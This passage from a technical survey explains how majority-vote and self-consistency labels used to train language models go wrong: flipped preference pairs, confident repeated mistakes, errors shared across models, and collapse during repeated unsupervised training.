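As Tian and colleagues describe it, the score uses the largest group whether or not that group agrees with the claim. Suppose a biography states that Ma was born in Lyon, and 18 of the 20 answers are "Paris". The false claim scores 0.9, the same as the true one would, because the score measures how sure the model is about the question. This still helps, because a model that is sure of an answer rarely writes a different one, but checking that the claim matches the largest group would be an obvious improvement.

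With ten texts for each of 296 people, the method yields up to 45 pairs per person. The table gives the average number of right and wrong claims per response on new people and medical conditions. It also includes the version that checks claims against Wikipedia.

| Task and model | Before | Agreement | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, Llama-1 | 13.8 right, 12.2 wrong | 10.6 right, 2.9 wrong | 14.8 right, 3.8 wrong |
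| Biographies, Llama-2 | 12.2 right, 5.2 wrong | 11.3 right, 2.1 wrong | 17.1 right, 2.0 wrong |
| Medical answers, Llama-1 | 10.8 right, 6.3 wrong | 12.3 right, 6.9 wrong | 10.9 right, 4.5 wrong |
| Medical answers, Llama-2 | 11.8 right, 6.8 wrong | 11.4 right, 4.8 wrong | 12.5 right, 3.5 wrong |

Training on agreement cut the number of wrong claims in Llama-1's biographies by about three quarters, but it also cut the number of right claims by nearly a quarter. Overall, the biographies contained about half as many claims. In medical answers, the same model made more right claims and more wrong ones. The paper's best-known figures, error rates 58% lower for biographies and 40% lower for medical answers, come from the Wikipedia version.

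Training on agreement doesn't always reduce the number of correct claims. When Tian and colleagues started from the chat version of Llama-2, it raised the number of correct claims in biographies from 19.0 to 20.9 and lowered the number of wrong ones from 6.4 to 4.8.

When they grouped the answers with GPT-3.5 instead of word matching, the share of correct claims in biographies fell from 84.0% to 79.4%. They suspect that word matching errs consistently in one direction, which does little harm to a ranking, whereas GPT-3.5 errs in both directions. The test covered only 59 people, so the difference may not be reliable.

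### Later methods for factual texts

*Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) samples several responses to a prompt, splits them into claims and groups the claims, without using questions. A response gains points for each claim in a large group and loses points for each claim in a small one, and the totals determine the DPO pairs. Unlike the score from Tian and colleagues, this score depends on what the claim states. However, it penalises a response for a true claim that no other response makes.

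Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, address the loss of correct claims. They argue that a reward based only on the share of claims that are true leads models to write cautious responses, since leaving out a doubtful fact always looks safe. To build a checklist of facts that a good response should contain, they sample eight responses from the starting model, extract the claims and keep those that Wikipedia supports. During training, a response earns reward for covering the checklist and for avoiding false claims.

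In the paper's tests, rewards based only on accuracy consistently reduced the models' coverage, while the checklist gave the best balance of accuracy and coverage. The method retrieves nothing during reinforcement learning, but it uses Wikipedia beforehand to determine what goes on the checklist, so it doesn't rely on agreement alone.

### Rewarding cluster share on free-form questions

Many questions in science or economics have answers of a few words or a sentence, and a judge model can group these answers by meaning. Zhang and colleagues' method, *EMPO* (entropy-minimised policy optimisation), rewards each response with its group's share of the samples. In the earlier example of ten samples, responses with the answer 1/2 receive 0.5, those with 1/3 receive 0.3 and those with 1/4 receive 0.2. Only the reward for 1/2 is above the average of 0.38, so training makes that answer more probable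 and the other two less probable.

EMPO is gentler than the majority-vote reward, which gives every minority answer nothing. Suppose 12 samples split into clusters of five, four, one, one and one. The second cluster earns 0.33, above the average reward of 0.31, so training makes both leading answers more probable. If the second one is correct, EMPO does less damage than the majority-vote reward would.

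Zhang and colleagues also drop prompts whose semantic entropy is very high or very low. When entropy is very high, the largest cluster is unreliable. When it is very low, the model has little left to learn, and further training could make it overconfident.

They trained on 18,000 free-form questions but tested on the multiple-choice benchmarks MMLU-Pro and GPQA. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with MMLU-Pro first.

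| Qwen2.5 model | Before | With five examples in the prompt | EMPO | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 6.8, 11.2 | 35.3, 13.8 | 34.1, 20.6 | 35.2, 17.1 |
| 7 billion | 32.1, 15.9 | 46.8, 23.5 | 50.1, 28.8 | 54.5, 33.8 |
| 14 billion | 32.7, 30.6 | 51.4, 33.2 | 58.8, 35.3 | 59.6, 35.6 |

The low starting scores in the first column exaggerate the gains. On GPQA, the two smaller models began well below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because they often failed to give an answer in the required form. Adding five worked examples to the prompt fixed much of this without any training. Compared with that stronger baseline, EMPO raised MMLU-Pro scores by 3.3 points for the middle model and 7.4 for the largest, but lowered the smallest model's score by 1.2. The most encouraging result is that EMPO came within a point of gold labels on both tests for the largest model.

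On mathematics, where simple rules can group the answers, training with EMPO worked about as well as training with gold labels. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.1% with EMPO and 46.8% with gold labels, and a three-billion-parameter Llama assistant model averaged 26.3% and 27.0%. EMPO didn't work on raw Llama 3 models because their answers were too inconsistent at the start.

Zhang and colleagues also counted how often at least one of a model's attempts at a mathematics problem was correct. The trained Qwen model did better than the untrained one when each had a few attempts, but with tens or hundreds the untrained model caught up and sometimes overtook it. They conclude that training mainly makes the model better at choosing among solutions it could already produce.

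### The pull towards typical answers

A mathematics problem has one right answer, so training a model to give it every time does no harm, but a request to name a piece by Beethoven has hundreds of right answers. If a model names the Fifth Symphony in six of ten samples, EMPO makes that answer more probable and the less common answers less probable, although all of them are correct. Preference pairs can do more harm by marking a good but unusual answer as rejected.

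Average similarity also favours compromise. Suppose five translations are formal and five are casual, with a similarity of 0.9 within each style and 0.5 between the two. An eleventh, bland translation has a similarity of 0.75 to each of the others, so its average is also 0.75, while theirs is about 0.69. The bland translation ranks first, although it may be nobody's favourite. The clustering step prevents this only if the two styles fall into separate clusters, and then it discards one of them.

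*Semantic Voting* measured the resulting loss of variety in the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. The spread of meanings among its translations fell by about a fifth for German, French and Spanish, and by 13% for Russian. Among its summaries, it fell by 11% to 16%. The variety of words hardly changed, so counting distinct words would have missed most of the effect. The researchers suggest raising the sampling temperature when variety matters, though that can make the outputs less coherent.

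With factual texts, the scores favour caution. A model's confidence is usually highest for the best-known facts, such as a musician's instrument, and lower for the details that make a biography worth reading, so leaving out those details raises a text's average score. Tian and colleagues also found that their trained models wrote in simpler, more direct sentences, with less storytelling, and sometimes gave the events of a life out of order. The scores covered only the claims, so they didn't reward good storytelling.

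This problem is smallest when the vote is on program outputs. Two programs that give the same outputs get the same score, so the vote doesn't push the model towards the usual style or algorithm. The same idea could help with other kinds of text. For a travel guide, a developer could base the vote on the opening hours and prices and leave the prose out of the score.

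## What happens to the labels when the majority is wrong?

In the earlier example, the ten samples contained five answers of 1/2, three of 1/3 and two of 1/4. Even if 1/2 is wrong, pairing the largest cluster with the smallest marks 1/2 as chosen and 1/4 as rejected. If 1/4 is correct, this produces a *flipped pair*, in which the rejected response is right and the chosen one is wrong. If 1/3 is correct, both responses in the pair are wrong.

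Pairing every majority response with every other response gives a mixture.

| Correct answer | One pair, largest against smallest | All 25 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Correctly labelled | 25 correctly labelled |
| 1/3 | Both sides wrong | 15 flipped, 10 with both sides wrong |
| 1/4 | Flipped | 10 flipped, 15 with both sides wrong |
| None of these | Both sides wrong | 25 with both sides wrong |

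When the majority is wrong, the number of flipped pairs in the last column is the majority's votes multiplied by the correct answer's votes. Prompts that the model nearly got right therefore produce the most flipped pairs. For example, 20 of the 25 pairs are flipped when the correct answer loses by five votes to four, compared with five when it loses by five votes to one.

### What each kind of pair teaches

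As a simplified example of the effect on the policy, suppose it picks directly among the three answers, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose also that training on one pair doubles the weight of the chosen answer, halves that of the rejected one and leaves the third unchanged, and that the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1.

| Pair | Correct answer | Its probability before | After |
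|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 over 1/3 (flipped) | 1/3 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| 1/2 over 1/4 (flipped) | 1/4 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 1/2 over 1/4 (both wrong) | 1/3 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

A flipped pair cuts the correct answer's probability to little more than a third of what it was. The pair with both sides wrong lowers that probability by nearly 30%, even though the correct answer isn't in the pair. The chosen answer was already the more common of the two, so doubling its weight adds more than halving the other's removes, which leaves the correct answer with a smaller share of the total. Real training changes whole solutions, which may share useful steps with correct ones, so these figures show only the direction of the effect.

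A reward model trained on a flipped pair learns to score the mistake above the correct solution. When both answers in a pair are wrong, it learns to score the more common mistake higher.

A pair of wrong answers can still help if the chosen answer is closer to the truth. Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, tested this on tasks where some answers are more wrong than others. If the shortest route through a network has length 5, for example, a route of length 8 is less wrong than one of length 11. They trained Llama-3 8B with DPO only on pairs of wrong answers, and up to 7% of its answers became correct.

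However, GPT-4o or a measure based on the gold answers decided which side of those pairs was better. When both answers are wrong, votes pick the better one only slightly more often than the 50% expected from guessing. Even among pairs with wide vote margins, the more frequent wrong answer was the less wrong one only about 56% of the time, and a stricter margin raised this to 57%.

### Systematic error and sampling error

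A majority can be wrong for two reasons. The first is *systematic error*, where the policy's most probable answer is wrong, so drawing more samples does not correct the majority. The second is *sampling error*, where the developer draws too few samples for the majority to match the most probable answer.

Wang, Wang and colleagues work out how the two combine when a question has only two possible answers. Let $B$ be 1 if the most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let $V$ be the probability that the majority of $m$ samples differs from the most probable answer. The probability $U$ of a wrong label is then

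$$U = (1-B)V + B(1-V) = B + (1-2B)V$$

The label is wrong with probability $V$ if the most probable answer is right ($B = 0$), and with probability $1-V$ if it is wrong ($B = 1$). The two errors therefore don't add. On a question with systematic error, only sampling error can produce a correct label, and drawing more samples makes that less likely.

Let $p$ be the probability that a single sample is right. Sampling error falls exponentially as the number of samples grows:

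$$V \le e^{-2m(p-1/2)^2}$$

The table compares this bound with the exact probabilities for two questions. Each sample is right with probability 0.6 on the first question and 0.4 on the second. The bound on $V$ is the same for both.

| Samples | Wrong majority, $p = 0.6$ | Wrong majority, $p = 0.4$ | Bound on $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 33 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| 65 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.27 |

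Increasing the number of samples from 9 to 65 nearly eliminates wrong labels on the first question and makes a wrong label nearly certain on the second. The bound is loose, but it correctly implies that halving the distance between $p$ and one half roughly quadruples the number of samples needed. At $p = 0.51$, it takes about 6,800 samples to reduce the chance of a wrong majority to 5%.

Wang, Wang and colleagues then derive a limit on how badly a model trained on these labels can do:

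$$R \le \hat{R} + \alpha + e^{-2m\gamma^2} + G_N$$

$R$ is the model's expected loss on new pairs with true labels, and $\hat{R}$ is its average loss on the training pairs with voted labels, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The third term accounts for sampling error, and $\gamma$ is the smallest distance between $p$ and one half on any prompt. The last term, $G_N$, shrinks as the number of training pairs $N$ grows.

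The remaining term, $\alpha$, is the fraction of prompts on which the policy's most probable answer is wrong. More samples, more pairs and a better fit to the training data don't change it. If $\alpha$ is 0.15, about 15% of the labels will be wrong even with unlimited samples. The formula gives only an upper limit, so the trained model may do better. It also treats the policy as fixed, but training changes the policy and can raise or lower $\alpha$.

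The derivation assumes that there are only two possible answers, that the samples are independent, and that no prompt has $p$ at exactly one half. With two answers, every wrong majority produces flipped pairs, and no pair has two wrong answers. If there are more possible answers, the correct one can win with far less than half the probability, as in the earlier case of a model that was right on 30% of samples.

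It is reasonable to treat repeated samples from one model on one fixed prompt as independent. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* instead assumes that a hidden factor, which could be the wording of the prompt, influences all the samples in a group. More samples would then show which answer the model gives most often to that wording, which may differ from the answer it gives most often across other wordings of the same question.

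### Why a threshold keeps confident mistakes

Suppose a developer draws nine samples on questions with two possible answers, and keeps a prompt only if at least seven samples agree. A vote threshold like this deals with sampling error, because an unstable majority is usually narrow, but it can't detect systematic error.

| Chance that one sample is right | Prompts kept | Wrong labels among those kept |
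|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95% | almost none |
| 0.6 | 26% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 26% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 95% | almost all |

The threshold removes most of the prompts in the middle rows. It treats the first and last rows identically, because their votes split in the same way and they differ only in the gold label. If the four rows contain 600, 150, 150 and 100 prompts, in that order, the threshold lowers the share of wrong labels from 25% to 18%, but the last row's share of those wrong labels rises from 40% to 71%. Weighting pairs by vote margin has a similar effect, because it gives confident mistakes as much influence as confident correct answers.

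Khanbayov and Kurban's condition on how widely wrong answers scatter can rule out confident mistakes, but checking it takes gold labels.

Unanimous mistakes are a partial exception, because they produce no pair. A majority-vote reward doesn't reinforce them either, since every sample earns the same reward and none is above average. In both cases, the mistake stays uncorrected. But if the developer raises the temperature to find a response to reject, as Prasad and colleagues did, a unanimous mistake can still produce a wrong label. On a question that the model consistently gets wrong, an unusual sample may be the correct one, and the correct answer is then labelled as rejected.

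### How often models repeat the same mistake

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the extreme case, which they call a *self-consistent error*. For each question, they had a model generate one answer by choosing the most likely token at each step, then sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. An error counted as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing and were wrong. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions.

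Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. A larger share of their errors were therefore ones that a vote can't reveal.

Semantic entropy separated inconsistent errors from correct answers well, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 across four models and both sets of questions. For self-consistent errors the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, about as good as guessing or worse. This follows largely from how self-consistent errors are defined, since 16 matching answers have almost no entropy, while some correct answers come with a little disagreement.

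High agreement short of unanimity can also be unreliable. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs by 53 students on a graduate computer science course, who drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4.1 was more consistent than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini but not more accurate. GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. GPT-4.1-mini reached that level in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of them.

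Sampling error explains little of this. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who asked, and the students wrote their own prompts. But each question had only two or three students on average, and Ding notes that a few questions seem to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer on record.

GPT-4.1 was not instructed to reason step by step when it answered these questions. On another set of questions, adding that instruction lowered GPT-4.1-mini's error rate at high agreement from 39% to 28%. The lower rate is closer to the one in five labels that Tong and Gong found to be wrong for the same model on this benchmark.

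Ding also tried three Claude models on 48 of the questions, with ten samples each. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of them and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement questions. The samples are small, but they show that a threshold can work for one model and fail for another from the same developer.

Easier questions produce fewer confident mistakes, but these can still make up a large share of the remaining errors. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, gave 99 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. DeepSeek got nine wrong, and for four of those, three more samples all repeated the mistake. Claude got eight wrong, and the same happened for two of them.

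Answers were also more stable than accurate in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave graduate economics problems to 38 models in five waves. When the models answered without explanation, they were right 55% of the time but changed their answers only 0.7 times on average across the waves.

### Where repeated mistakes come from

Some mistakes are common in the text models learn from. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, while a smaller version said the mirror will shatter. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person.

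Larger models generally did worse at the time. Lin, Hilton and Evans suggest that the larger models had learned the training text better, including its falsehoods. They also chose difficult questions, dropping many that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. The models tested are now obsolete and the trend with size may not hold today, but the mechanism matters for voting because if a misconception is the most likely continuation of a question, most samples will repeat it.

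The form of a question can also produce agreement. Ding shuffled the four options in 48 GPQA questions and drew new samples. The content of the majority answer stayed the same across the different orders on only 35% of the questions for GPT-4.1-mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, regardless of which answer was there. Some of their apparent confidence in an answer therefore came from its position in the list.

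Post-training seems to make the problem worse. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 for raw models but only 0.51 for models trained to follow instructions. In 68% of cases where the trained models were confidently wrong, ten further samples all gave the same false name or fact. Developers often start from such a model because it follows the required answer format, but its votes may be less useful for identifying wrong answers.

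### Mistakes that different models share

Polling several models instead of one helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on two large collections of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time in one collection and 42% in the other, compared with 33% and 13% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend among 130 models.

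Comparing with random choice can exaggerate how far agreement exceeds chance, because models may share a preference for certain answer positions. Ding allowed for this by keeping each model's own distribution of wrong letters. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave the same wrong answer on 10 of the 14 questions that both got wrong, or 71%, compared with an expected 38%. For Claude Opus 4.7, the wrong answers matched on six of 12 questions, too few to rule out chance.

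When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer.

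Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much information such a panel contains. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people served as the gold label. If $k$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $r$, their number of effective independent votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

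Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise that number above 2.6. The nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99%. People also disagreed on many of the items, so some of these errors may be defensible readings.

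Recent models also fail together on mathematics. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 problems from MATH-500. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. No vote among these models could exceed 94.8% accuracy, because a vote can only select an answer that some model gave. Correlations between pairs of models predicted a joint failure rate of only about 2.3%. The 5.2% figure is a rough estimate, with a 95% interval from 3.0% to 8.1%, and any problem whose recorded answer is wrong would also appear as a joint failure.

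Choosing models from different developers may help less than choosing more accurate ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, and their errors have correlation $r$, the joint rate is

$$e_1 e_2 + r\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

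Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is 0.36. The share of false claims that both accept is then 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this share to 8.2%, while halving each model's error rate at the original correlation reduces it to 4.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured those two average correlations within and across model families, using classifiers applied to the models' internal activations. The actual joint rate was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of classifier, the rate was slightly higher across families. When they used the models' written verdicts instead, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

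Tan and colleagues report a more encouraging figure. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Their test was much stricter than counting how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong, because the larger model could also answer correctly, vary its answers or repeat a different mistake, and a question without listed options leaves more ways to be wrong. A second model may therefore disagree with many of the mistakes that the first always repeats, even though agreement between the two is weak evidence that both are right.

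## Does repeated training entrench wrong answers?

Repeated training can entrench wrong answers. If a developer trains a model on its majority answers, draws new samples and takes another vote, a wrong answer that won the first vote will probably win the second by a larger margin, because training has made it more common. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop for the majority-vote reward. Samples with the wrong answer receive the reward, correct samples receive nothing, and the wrong answer takes a larger share of the next vote. In long training runs, models have also started to get questions wrong that they used to answer correctly.

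### How a majority grows

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out how fast this happens. They start from the same goal as DPO, high reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The policy that best meets this goal takes the reference model's probability for each solution $y$, multiplies it by a factor that depends on the reward $r$, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

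$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $Z(x)$ does the rescaling. The majority-vote reward is always 1 or 0, so the factor is $e^{1/\beta}$ for solutions that reach the majority answer and 1 for all others. If the majority answer has probability $p$ before training, its probability afterwards is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

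Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^{1/\beta}$. When $\beta$ is 1, that factor is about 2.72, and a majority answer that starts with a probability of 0.50 rises to 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95 after one, two and three rounds. The table applies this to a policy that gives the answers 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Rounds | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
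|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so the numbers are the same whether 1/2 is right or wrong. If 1/3 is correct, three rounds cut its probability to about a tenth of what it was.

The calculation assumes that each round uses the latest policy as its reference model. If the penalty always compared the policy with the original model, the majority answer's probability in this example would never rise above 0.73. Prasad and colleagues reset the reference model before each round of DPO, so their penalty doesn't prevent that probability from growing round after round either.

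### What the theorem assumes

In practice, the algorithm takes a small step towards the best policy and then votes again. He and colleagues model each step as covering a fraction $\eta$ of the distance from $p$ to $p'$. Let $\epsilon$ be the combined probability of all the other answers. Once $\epsilon$ is small, the next step changes it to approximately

$$\epsilon' \approx \epsilon\left(1 - \eta\,(1 - e^{-1/\beta})\right)$$

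In the theorem, the majority answer's probability converges to 1. With $\beta$ at 1 and steps that cover a tenth of the distance, the other answers lose about 6% of their remaining probability at each step, so that probability halves about every 11 steps. The final policy can still write different solutions, but they all reach the answer that won the first vote.

The proof assumes that every step covers at least a minimum fraction of the distance. It also makes the much stronger assumption that the majority answer never changes. He and colleagues argue that an answer whose probability keeps rising will stay the most probable, and that a large enough vote will keep selecting it. That is reasonable for one question on its own. In a normal training run, though, learning from one question also changes the answers to others, and a vote among eight samples sometimes picks a less probable answer.

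To check the assumptions, they trained a model on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per vote. The majority answer never changed. Its share of the samples started at only 7% to 15%, rose at each of the first ten steps, and was about 99% or more after 50 steps.

Another experiment trained a model on 25 MATH-500 problems, again one at a time, with 100 passes each. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more certain of its existing top answer. This experiment rewarded the model's certainty about its own text instead of using votes, so it supports the general idea of sharpening but doesn't test the formula.

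The theorem predicts less damage than long training runs cause. If the first majority vote is right on 60 of 100 training questions, the final policy should always get those 60 right and the other 40 wrong. That 60% is usually higher than the model's initial accuracy on single answers.

### Reward rises while accuracy falls

He and colleagues then trained the raw version of Qwen3-1.7B on DAPO-17k, a collection of about 17,000 mathematics problems, using votes among eight samples. They tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. At first, majority votes worked as well as gold labels or slightly better. As training continued, the majority-vote reward kept rising while test accuracy fell. The rewards also became less accurate, meaning wrong answers were winning more of the votes.

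Adjusting the sampling temperature, the number of updates per batch, the drift penalty or the number of samples rarely prevented an eventual decline. The most stable combination of settings lasted until about step 1,000, or roughly four passes through the data.

Adding a drift penalty with $\beta$ at 0.005 delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. At that setting, the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ in the formula is $e^{200}$, a number with 87 digits, so the penalty barely restrains the majority answer, which may explain the short delay.

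Drawing more samples made training collapse sooner. Runs with 32 samples collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer stayed stable for a full pass. A larger vote selects the leading answer more consistently, which probably helps that answer displace the others. Wang, Wang and colleagues found instead that accuracy was more stable with larger votes when they trained a small Qwen mathematics model on AMC. AMC is a much smaller set of problems, and the specialised model's majority answers were probably correct more often from the start.

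The GRPO algorithm may add to the problem. It divides rewards by their spread within each group of samples, and *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) points out that this gives weak majorities a disproportionate influence. If a fraction $f$ of the samples gives the majority answer, training pushes each of those solutions up with a strength of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

The push toward each majority solution has a strength of 2.0 when the majority has 20% of the votes, 1.0 at 50% and 0.33 at 90%, so it is strongest when the majority is least reliable. Weighting preference pairs by vote margin does the opposite.

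The timing of the collapse depended heavily on the model. A raw 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed by step 40, and a raw 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by step 200. A Qwen model of the same size that had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from training on gold labels. For this reason, He and colleagues suggest using the time to collapse as a low-compute test of which models are worth training. They define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of rewards match those from gold labels, so the test requires gold labels, although they describe it as needing none.

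Wrong labels appear to help cause the collapse as well as result from it. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that obtaining true labels, mostly for problems where the vote was wrong, substantially reduced the collapse in Qwen3 and Phi-4-mini models.

### Small training sets stay stable

He and colleagues also varied the number of training problems. Each run made 600 updates with 32 problems per update, so runs with fewer problems repeated each one more often.

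| Training problems | Passes through the set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 38 | Collapsed |
| 2,048 | 9 | Collapsed |
| 8,192 | 2 | Collapsed |
| 16,384 | 1 | Collapsed |

They repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds. The runs with 32 problems never collapsed, and the runs with 512 always did.

The most stable runs repeated each question 600 times, so repetition is not what ruins the model. He and colleagues think that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing how it approaches others. In support, they found that the model drifted about twice as far from its starting point when trained on 512 problems as when trained on 32.

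"Stable" here means that the model remained accurate on other problems and that its rewards didn't break down. Wrong majority answers to a small set of problems can still become permanent, which is a serious problem if the developer needs answers to those same questions. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. The model's majority answers were nearly all wrong from the start. The average share of its answers that matched the most common one rose towards 100%, and accuracy fell to zero.

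### One answer to every question

In an earlier study, *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues show what a model can look like after the collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, using votes among 32 samples, and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC.

Training on MATH or on older AIME problems gave roughly the same best accuracy as training with gold labels. On DAPO, accuracy at first rose as fast as with gold labels, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three quarters of the level eventually reached with gold labels, and then fell. The MATH run also collapsed when it continued beyond two passes. Peak accuracy was about double the starting accuracy on all three sets, although this model's starting scores are often misleadingly low.

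When the model collapsed, its reward jumped and its outputs moved sharply away from those of the starting model. Shafayat and colleagues read some of these outputs and found strings of practically random tokens, followed by the same final answer whatever the question. A model that always answers 1/2, for example, earns the maximum reward because its vote on every question is unanimous.

This kind of collapse requires the majority answer to change on nearly every question, including those the model used to get right, which violates the theorem's main assumption. Accuracy can therefore fall far below that of the first vote.

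Shafayat and colleagues suggest that large, difficult sets encourage the shortcut because new questions keep producing disagreement, and giving them all the same answer may be easier to learn than solving them. In a small set, the samples for each question soon agree, so training has nothing more to reinforce. After they trained on the 30 AIME 2024 problems, the model almost always settled on one response per question, but its accuracy remained high.

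### Correct answers disappear from the samples

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems through training. As in *TTRL*, they trained models on unlabelled test questions with 64 votes each. They classified each problem by the share of its samples that were correct near the start and at the end. A *degraded* problem started at 50% or more and fell by over 20 percentage points. A *learned* problem started below 15% and reached at least 50%.

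The table gives the percentage of problems in four of their six categories.

| Model and benchmark | Degraded | Learned | Right throughout | Wrong throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 53.8 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 36.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AMC | 12.0 | 1.2 | 24.1 | 55.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 13.8 | 0.6 | 63.0 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AMC | 1.2 | 0.0 | 48.2 | 47.0 |

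On MATH-500, the Llama model got worse on 269 problems and learned one. The degraded problems lost 63 points on average, so the imbalance isn't explained by the definitions, which make it easier for a problem to count as degraded than as learned. Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three models, got worse on only 0.8% of the problems and learned 0.4%.

The damage was worst on problems of medium difficulty. If a model nearly always fails on a problem, its accuracy can't fall much, and if it nearly always succeeds, the vote reinforces the right answer. On problems in between, a plausible mistake can get more votes than the correct answer and be reinforced instead.

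Lin and colleagues then looked at the MATH-500 problems that the Llama model ended up getting wrong. The correct answer won about 58% of the votes on these problems early in training, but almost none by the final third. While majority answers were still changing often, 41.1% of the samples were correct, and once the changes stopped, only 3.3% were. They call the early period the *Correct-Answer Extinction Window*. Problems that degraded rarely recovered. When the correct answer loses a close vote, training makes it rarer, so it tends to lose the next vote by more, until it hardly appears in the samples.

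The theorem assumes a constant majority, which does not hold during this window because the lead passes back and forth between answers. The assumption fits the later period better, after one answer has taken over. If the first majorities had kept growing, many of these problems would have ended with the correct answer.

Lin and colleagues report that the Llama model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, and argue that average accuracy hides losses on individual problems. But the 52.1% is hard to reconcile with the counts in the table, which imply a final accuracy of at most about 45% even on generous assumptions. The figures would be consistent if the 52.1% came from the best point in training and the counts from the end.

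The majority answer starts changing less often before accuracy drops, and a developer can measure this without gold labels, so it can serve as a warning. Lin and colleagues use the frequency of these changes to trigger their remedies.

### One round of training can also do harm

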